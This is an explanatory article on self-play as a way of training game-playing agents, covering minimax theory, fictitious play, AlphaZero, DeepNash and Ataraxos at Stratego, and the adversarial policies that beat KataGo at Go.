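# Self-play and interaction with other agents as sources of capability in learning systems

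## What self-play and learning from other agents are

Self-play trains a program to act in a game by having it play against copies of itself. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, in *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, trace the idea to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. Both sides used the same function to judge positions, and both updated it as they played. AlphaZero later used self-play to exceed human level at chess and Go. A program can also learn from players from elsewhere, such as scripted programs, separately trained programs or people. Such players do things the learner would not have tried, but a copy is always available and always about as good as the learner. Which of these advantages matters more is not obvious and depends a good deal on the game.

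### Agents, policies and kinds of game

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts) learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward, then repeats the process as the situation changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In chess, the only reward might come at the end of the game, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

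A single learner's environment follows the same rules throughout training. If a second learner is added, each becomes part of the other's environment, so the environment keeps changing as they learn. An action that worked earlier may fail later because the other agent has learned to counter it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties of training several agents together and presents self-play as one way to manage it.

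What players have to learn depends on how their rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, such as Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so the whole problem is coordination. Mixed-motive games lie in between, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In the version Zhang and colleagues give, two prisoners serve 2 years each if both stay silent and 7 each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, but both serve less time if neither confesses than if both do.

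### From the latest copy to live people

Self-play and training with other agents are the two ends of a range. At the self-play end, the learner plays its latest copy, so both sides improve at once and each game supplies experience from every player's position. A little further along, the opponents include past copies, which the program saves at intervals and draws from. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which a parameter, δ, controls the draw. At 0, all saved copies are equally likely to be drawn, and at 1, only the latest is used. Hernandez and colleagues point out that with equal draws, the learner meets early versions most often over a whole run because they have been available longest, and these versions often play almost at random.

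Hernandez and colleagues' formal definition of self-play requires every stored policy to derive, directly or indirectly, from the policy being trained. Others use the term more loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, also include methods that train a population of policies side by side.

Separately trained copies of the same algorithm fall just outside self-play. They may differ only in their random seeds, but in some games that is enough to make each unfamiliar with how the others play. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, note that an agent can do dramatically worse with players from another run than with its own copies. Agents trained by different algorithms are further from self-play, and so are scripted programs, whose rules a person wrote.

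A system can also learn from people, either from records of their games or by playing against them. Records are plentiful for popular games, but they don't show how a player would respond to a move that nobody made. A developer who wants an opponent from this data must first train a model to imitate the players. Live opponents do respond and adapt, but they are slow. According to Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver's *TDLeaf(λ)*, the backgammon program TD-Gammon trained on several hundred thousand games against itself, which is more than most programs could play against people.

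### Four meanings of "generalises"

Researchers who write that a trained agent "generalises" may mean any of four things:

- It copes with **new opponents**: the game is the same, but the adversary played no part in training and may be looking for weaknesses.
- It copes with **new partners**: it has to coordinate with a person, or with an agent from elsewhere. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.
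- It copes with **new environments** of the same game, such as another map, race track or kitchen layout.
- Its skill carries over to **different tasks**, as it would if a language model trained on card games became better at mathematics.

An agent can play perfectly with copies of itself and fail completely with another agent. MacQueen and Wright give a common-payoff game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both earn 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. If one training run settles on *a* and another on *b*, each agent always earns 1 with its own copy and 0 with the other agent. They fail together because they have learned different conventions, meaning arbitrary but stable ways of coordinating, not because either has learned to play badly. More practice with copies would not reveal the problem.

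### The minimax guarantee and exploitability

For new opponents in two-player zero-sum games there is a theorem. Write the game as a table $A$ of payoffs to the row player. The row player picks moves with probabilities $p$ and the column player with probabilities $q$, so the row player's average payoff is $p^\top A q$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_p \min_q \, p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \, p^\top A q \;=\; v.$$

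If the row player must announce its probabilities first and the column player then picks the most damaging reply, the row player can still secure $v$. If the column player must announce first, it can hold the row player to the same $v$, which is called the value of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, meaning that no other policy scores higher against that opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses its policy from such a pair averages at least the game's value to that player against any opponent. *Student of Games*, a 2021 paper on a single learning algorithm for many games, calls this "perfect defence".

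Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that. For player 1's policy $\pi_1$ it is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1) \;=\; \max_{\pi_2} u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;-\; v_2,$$

where $u_2$ is the opponent's average payoff and $v_2$ is what the opponent would get at equilibrium. This is the form in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023); other works average the figure over both seats. Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, so that the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every round. One who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of ¼: paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Only the equal mixture reaches zero.

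A strategy with zero exploitability guards against the strongest opponent but can win less than possible against a weak one. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average, while paper would win every time. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines this missed gain as the payoff of a best response minus the value of the game.

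The guarantee also requires exactly two players. MacQueen and Wright show why with a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. It is a Nash equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to attack each other while player 0 relaxes, because nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A player who switched to attacking player 0 would win a point from player 0 but lose one to the other attacker. But if players 1 and 2 both switch at the same time, each gains a point and player 0 loses two, despite having played an equilibrium strategy throughout. Even with two players, the theorem covers only one fixed table of payoffs, so the guarantee does not carry over to a changed map or a different task.

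The guarantee holds for a policy that has reached equilibrium, and approximately for one that has come close. Self-play yields whatever policy the program has when training stops, which may be neither. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as chess, but can cycle where information is hidden. Even in chess, the proof applies to an idealised procedure, so how close a particular network has come after a finite amount of training has to be measured.

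### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of this circling. If the first policy always plays rock, a policy trained as a best response to it will always play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so the cycle repeats. Each policy beats the previous one in every round, so a chart of results against the previous version would show steady progress even though exploitability stays at 1 throughout.

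George Brown proposed a different procedure in 1951, fictitious play. Each player best responds to the opponent's entire record of past moves, as if that record were a fixed mixture. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out what happens when both players open with rock and settle ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. After one rock, paper is the best reply, and it remains so for three rounds. The record then holds 1 rock and 3 papers. Against that record scissors would have earned 2 points, paper 1 and rock −3, so both players switch to scissors, for five rounds. Seven rocks follow, then nine papers, each run two rounds longer than the last. Wang's formulas give these totals:

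| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

The runs get longer, but each is a smaller share of all the rounds played so far, and the average approaches one third for each move. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The latest policy does not approach equilibrium, because each player still makes one predictable move in any given round. A developer who wants to benefit from the theorem has to keep the average, for instance by picking a past policy at random before each game and playing it to the end.

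Fictitious play can also converge slowly. In the table, a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least at this square-root rate, but Wang refuted this with a ten-move game in which it converges at a cube-root rate. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then used games built up from rock-paper-scissors to prove that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. In one with 20 moves per player, a tenfold improvement takes about ten thousand times as many rounds. These games were designed to be slow, but they show that averaging isn't guaranteed to converge in a reasonable time in every game.

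Outside zero-sum games, even the average of play can fail to converge. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, replays a game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, which resembles rock-paper-scissors except that the payoffs do not sum to zero. From Shapley's starting point, the players repeat the same moves in runs that grow exponentially longer. Each new run is a large share of all play so far, so the average never settles.

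Neural networks trained in small steps show a milder form of the same behaviour. Hernandez and colleagues trained networks for 10,000 episodes on a repeated rock-paper-scissors game in which players remember the last three rounds. Networks that played only against their latest copy visibly cycled and lost the ability to beat styles they had beaten before. Drawing opponents from all past copies, the neural counterpart of fictitious play, seemed to reduce the cycling but not end it. The researchers judged this by eye from plots, so the evidence shows that cycling occurs but gives little information about its size.

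*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's probabilities towards whatever earned more reward, did at least as well in self-play as methods derived from fictitious play and its relatives. The study compared seven algorithms across 7,000 training runs and computed exact exploitability in five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. The result challenges what had for some years been the usual conclusion, that plain self-play is unsafe wherever information is hidden. The likely reason for the methods' success is a bonus for keeping play random, set higher than is usual in single-agent problems, together with limits on the size of each update. Both discourage abrupt swings between pure strategies,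 such as from always playing rock to always playing paper. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that suitably regularised policy-gradient learning reaches an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are much alike, that they tried one representative of each rival family, and that training stopped at 10 million steps. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that self-play against the latest copy must cycle; whether it does depends on the details of the update.

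### Two expectations

The main argument for self-play is that it should give a learner an opponent who is always at the right level. A beginner who plays a master loses every game and learns little about which moves were less bad, while a copy of the beginner starts at the same level and improves at the same pace. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses this to explain why AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play alone, trained in days when its predecessor AlphaGo, which also used human games, had needed weeks or months. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero examples in order from easy to hard. Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum when the learners create it for one another by improving.

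In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) directly compares self-play with training against a scripted player in a small experiment. Big 2 is a four-player card game won by the first player to shed all their cards. Patwa trained the same network in three ways, then tested each version against three copies of a scripted player, where an equally strong player would win 25% of games. The network won 43.5% of games after training against its latest copy, 40.6% after training against past copies, and 37.8% after training against the same script used in the test. Patwa suggests that the script kept steering games into the same few situations, while the latest copy kept exposing mistakes that still mattered.

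These numbers are tentative because each comes from a single training run. The latest-copy learner also collected experience from all four seats, while the learner that faced the script collected it from only one, so the latest-copy learner had far more decisions to learn from per game. Adding a moderate bonus for random play raised the win rate from 37.1% to 43.5%, a bigger difference than any that came from the choice of opponent.

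The second expectation is that other agents supply behaviour the learner would not produce by itself. Copies of the learner share its blind spots, so if none of them tries a certain attack, the learner gets no practice against it, however many games it plays. A classic example is KnightCap, an early chess program that learned how to weigh features of a position. Baxter and colleagues put it on a public internet server, where it played people and other programs, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2110 in 308 games. A second version started from the same settings and played 600 games against itself. The server-trained version beat it by 89 points to 11 in a 100-game match.

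Part of that margin comes from repetition. KnightCap chose its moves deterministically, so its games against itself were nearly all alike and nothing like games between people of the same strength. In backgammon, the dice prevent this, which helps explain why self-play worked so well for TD-Gammon. Six hundred games is also very few for self-play, whose main practical advantage is that it can produce many games with little effort. But the server had another advantage, which belongs to the first expectation. Most people there preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap faced stronger opponents as it improved.

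## Board games learned by self-play alone

Self-play has had its clearest successes in two-player board games. These games are zero-sum, so no opponent can gain much against a program that plays close to equilibrium, and a computer can play them millions of times without human help. Programs that learned this way have beaten the strongest opponents of their day at chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and Stratego. It is less clear how much self-play contributed, because most of these programs had other advantages too.

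### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre. Samuel chose the features by hand, and the program adjusted the weights to bring its score for the current position closer to the score from the look-ahead. The look-ahead score was usually better because it took later positions into account. AlphaZero later used search in a similar way, to produce better training targets.

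Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that estimated the chance of winning. After each move, the program nudged its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After 1.5 million games against itself, one version played nearly as well as the best humans. It also changed how experts play. With an opening roll of 4-1, most had used the 1 to put a piece on an exposed point, hoping to cover it next turn. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the back pieces higher, and most experts switched to that move. The network's input included features that Tesauro had designed, so the program started with more than the bare rules.

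Learning chess by self-play took longer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two earlier programs that learned from self-play, Meep and Giraffe. Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games and Giraffe reached a similar standard, but by then the best conventional chess programs were far stronger than any human. Meep and Giraffe also relied on the same kind of search as those programs, with many hand-made refinements.

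### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. AlphaZero followed two months later as a more general version that also learned chess and shogi. Both use a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that turns a position $s$ into two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, $v$, predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

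The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. The network then evaluates the new position, and the search uses this value to update its average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

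These are usually better than the network's first guess because they take account of what might happen next. The program picks its moves from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for both sides and plays the game to the end, which gives a result $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes overfitting to particular games less likely.

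Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the search visits them 600, 150 and 50 times, then $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is roughly 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the second term is 1.41. It would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If the network had also predicted a result of 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, the first term would add 0.9², or 0.81. Training reduces both errors a little, so the next search starts from better estimates and produces a better target.

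The training data must be updated as the network improves. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from its latest 500,000 games, so games by weaker, earlier versions dropped out as new ones came in. The best network so far generated all the games, and a new network replaced it only if it scored 55% against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games by playing the latest network against itself, which is self-play in the narrowest sense.

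The kind of search also matters. Conventional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the score of a single final position back up the tree. If the network badly misjudged that position, the error could decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages the network's evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors then tend to cancel out.

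### Training time and match results

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each board game and tested each network in a 100-game match at one minute per move. The opponents included Stockfish and Elmo, then the champion chess and shogi programs.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
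| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because so many chips ran at once. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, to generate the games. One such chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone. DeepMind used only 64 chips, of a newer type, to train the network.

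Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

The chess result depends partly on the match conditions. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, while AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, so the hardware was not comparable. But Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of the 12 most popular human openings, all of which it had discovered in self-play, so its advantage did not depend on a few favourite openings. However, Stockfish and Elmo were designed to play well in general, not to find a particular weakness. People later found Go positions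 in which self-play programs lose to relative newcomers, as Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes.

### Why Stratego needs a different method

In Stratego, each player sets up 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board.

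AlphaZero's search starts from the current position, which a Stratego player does not know. Guessing the hidden pieces many times, searching each guess as if it were true, and averaging the results leads to a systematic mistake. Suppose the opponent's flag is equally likely to be at A or B, and attacking the wrong one loses the game. Each guess fixes the flag's location, so the search finds that waiting a move and then attacking the right square always wins. It therefore scores waiting as a certain win, even though the player learns nothing by waiting.

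Hidden information also makes predictability a weakness. A chess player loses nothing by always choosing the best move, but a Stratego player who always puts the flag in the same corner soon loses it to an opponent who has noticed. Good players vary their set-ups and sometimes bluff, and the value of a bluff depends on how often they make the same move with a piece that really is strong.

Search can handle these problems in poker by keeping a probability for every hand the opponent might hold, since Texas hold'em has only about a thousand such hands. Stratego has too many possibilities for poker methods to list. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible starting set-ups at 10⁶⁶ and the size of the game tree at 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

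### DeepNash: self-play without search

Perolat and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built DeepNash, which does not use search. Its network receives its own pieces, whatever both players know about the opponent's pieces, and the last 40 moves. It outputs probabilities for where to place pieces and how to move them. It keeps no explicit estimate of what each hidden piece is.

Plain self-play can circle around an equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, and averaging over past policies is awkward when each policy is a large network. DeepNash uses a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which changes the rewards so that the latest policy itself settles down. The program keeps a reference policy, $\rho$, and compares each player's current policy, $\pi$, with it. When player $i$ chooses action $a_i$, it pays a charge of

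$$d_i = \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. The charge is positive if the player now chooses that action more often than the reference policy does, and negative if it chooses it less often. The opponent receives whatever the player pays, so player 1's reward $r_1$ becomes $r_1 - d_1 + d_2$ and the game stays zero-sum. Self-play in this altered game converges to a single point. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, but it becomes the new reference policy and the process starts again.

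Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.2 and both reference policies start at 99.9% heads. After the first round, the players show heads 89.6% and 26.3% of the time. Applying the formula again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%.

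The proof of convergence covers small games like this one. For Stratego, even finding a best response takes too much computation, so nobody can compute DeepNash's exploitability, and the evidence has to come from matches. In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games against top human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42. This put it third in both the yearly and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had played in training.

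Some of DeepNash's play resembles that of human experts. In one game, it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak Scout, as if the Scout were its highest-ranking piece. The opponent responded with a Spy, the one piece that can capture the highest-ranking piece, and lost the Spy to the Scout. Nobody programmed this tactic, but people helped in other ways. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team used what he found to improve the program. The team also added filters that removed very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes. "Self-play alone" therefore describes DeepNash's training games better than it describes the whole project.

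### Ataraxos: guessing the hidden pieces

In Stratego, DeepNash reached expert level but did not surpass the best humans. Ataraxos surpassed them and cost far less to train. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, put the cost at a few thousand dollars.

Ataraxos also learned by self-play. According to notes on Sokota's lecture of the same title (2025), one network chooses the starting set-up a square at a time and learns only from whether that set-up won or lost. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). To stop the policy from cycling, the researchers made large changes to it early in training and small ones later. This fits Rudolph and colleagues' earlier finding that ordinary policy-gradient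 methods can work with hidden information if their settings limit abrupt changes.

The bigger difference from DeepNash is in how Ataraxos chooses moves during a game. A second network, the belief network, is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, the program samples some plausible arrangements from this network instead of listing all of them. It plays out the candidate moves in each arrangement and chooses one based on the results. This avoids the flag mistake as long as the policy used to play out the games receives only the information a real player would have. Such a policy can't wait a move and then attack the right square, because it has no information about which square is right.

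Ataraxos's main training run used 16 GPUs for a week, and its belief network took four GPUs another four days. The total of 128 GPU-days is consistent with the researchers' cost figure. DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 TPUs. By the Ataraxos team's reckoning, the bill for that much computation in 2025 would have been between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepNash also played roughly 5.5 billion games, about 34 times as many as Ataraxos.

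In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, notes that Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout. Niemeijer knew this and could spend the series looking for weaknesses, which de Boer considered a large handicap for the program. This made the series a harder test than AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, because Stockfish did not adapt to its opponent. But Niemeijer had only twenty games in which to find a weakness, while a program could train against Ataraxos for millions.

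Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it at the 2025 world championship, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

### What carried over to other games

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and almost all the same settings for its three games. The main exception was the random noise in the search, which the researchers scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a single method could be both general and strong. Moving from Go to chess tested the method because Go's simple, symmetrical rules suit this kind of network, while chess has pawns that move only forward and special rules such as castling.

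The Ataraxos team repeated this kind of test with hidden information. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the system also beat top human players at other strategy games with different rules. According to InternetUA, the system beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game, and the best existing programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu. It also learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game, though a high score with copies of itself would not show that it could play with strangers.

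AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game from random parameters, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while the shogi network takes a 9 × 9 board and chooses among 11,259, so the chess network could not have taken a shogi position as input. Silver and colleagues therefore did not test whether skill at chess helps with shogi. They also used the standard board and rules throughout, so their results do not show how well a network would play a changed version of the same game. The policies did generalise to new opponents, including conventional chess programs that choose moves in a very different way.

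### How much was due to self-play?

Search accounts for a large part of AlphaGo Zero's strength. In DeepMind's tests, the fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network chose moves by itself. That is a gap of 2,130 points, and a lead of only 200 means winning about three games in four. Without search, AlphaGo Zero was well below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. Search also contributed to the network's own rating, because the network had learned its moves by imitating search.

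Search is less essential in some other games. DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego without it, and it is unclear how much of Ataraxos's lead over DeepNash comes from search, because the two programs were also trained differently. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a stronger result without search in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Its network, trained by plain policy-gradient self-play with a reward only for winning or losing, beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. By contrast, Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, credit new search methods for their superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

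AlphaZero uses a game's exact rules in its search, to work out which positions a move can lead to, and in its training, to decide who has won. A program without search still needs the rules to score its training games. DeepNash never looks ahead, but it learned from billions of games in which the computer applied every rule correctly and scored every result automatically. Few activities outside games can be simulated and scored this way.

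The number of games is just as important. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played over 200 times as many in nine hours. The Ataraxos team wrote a simulator that makes millions of moves a second on GPUs. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs over 40 million frames a second on a single GPU, and they trained their champion in a week on four. DeepNash cost perhaps a thousand times as much as Ataraxos. Both relied on self-play, so faster simulation and more efficient learning are better explanations for the difference.

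The most direct evidence for self-play itself comes from another AlphaGo Zero experiment, in which DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting the experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting from random play. This suggests that relying on human games limited the network as well as helping it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of search while the other network learned from human moves.

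A cleaner test would train two identical programs with the same search and the same number of games, one against its own copies and the other against varied outside opponents. DeepMind did not report such a comparison for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. The comparison would be difficult to run at the highest level, because once a program is stronger than every outside opponent, only its copies can match it.

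## How an outside opponent beat superhuman Go programs

An outside opponent can beat a program without being stronger overall. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but lost to human amateurs. It won by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges and that self-play had rarely produced. This kind of opponent, called an adversarial policy, learns to make a particular program play badly instead of learning to play well in general.

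### Robots that fell over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. The robots had practised against past copies for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each robot's policy, the "victim", and trained a new policy to beat it. A frozen opponent acts like part of the environment, so the attacker faced an ordinary single-agent learning problem. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total.

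In the running game, an ordinary blocker trained through self-play stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the attacker stopped it 86% of the time. The attacker lay on the ground in contorted positions the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, which then won 99% of its games against the attacker. The same change made the runner do worse against an ordinary blocker. The attacker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone did not explain its wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

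The attack was less reliable in wrestling, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents.

Extra training against the first attacker cut its win rate in the running game to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. These robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. Researchers could test that in Go, where programs play at a superhuman level.

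### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose to attack it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but had no access to the network's parameters. In games, it could only place stones or pass.

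The attacker started from random parameters and played against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's tree search uses a single network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so the attacker first played an early saved version of KataGo that did not search. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to the latest version with more and more search.

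The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

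### The ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The second attacker builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but doesn't take them. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

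More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout these tests:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

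Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its new opponents' moves, and a player this weak would normally win almost no games.

People were much better at using the method against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two more programs.

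### Why copies did not find the flaw

A network learns that a position is dangerous from games in which similar positions lead to losses. When KataGo plays itself, the network that overrates the ring's safety also chooses the opponent's moves. It gives a low value to moves that surround the ring, so the ring tends to survive and the result reinforces the mistake. Search has trouble correcting this because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

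Rings are also rare. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a KataGo developer estimated that they had appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. That was too few for the network to learn a general way of judging them.

The network probably applies rules that work for ordinary groups. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview with the program's creator, gives an example. A possible eye usually fails if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule does not hold when a group loops back on itself. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests a more specific error, in which the network may pass a tally of partial eyes from stone to stone, go round the ring more than once, and count enough eyes to make the group look safe. Wu says people are still not sure of the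 cause.

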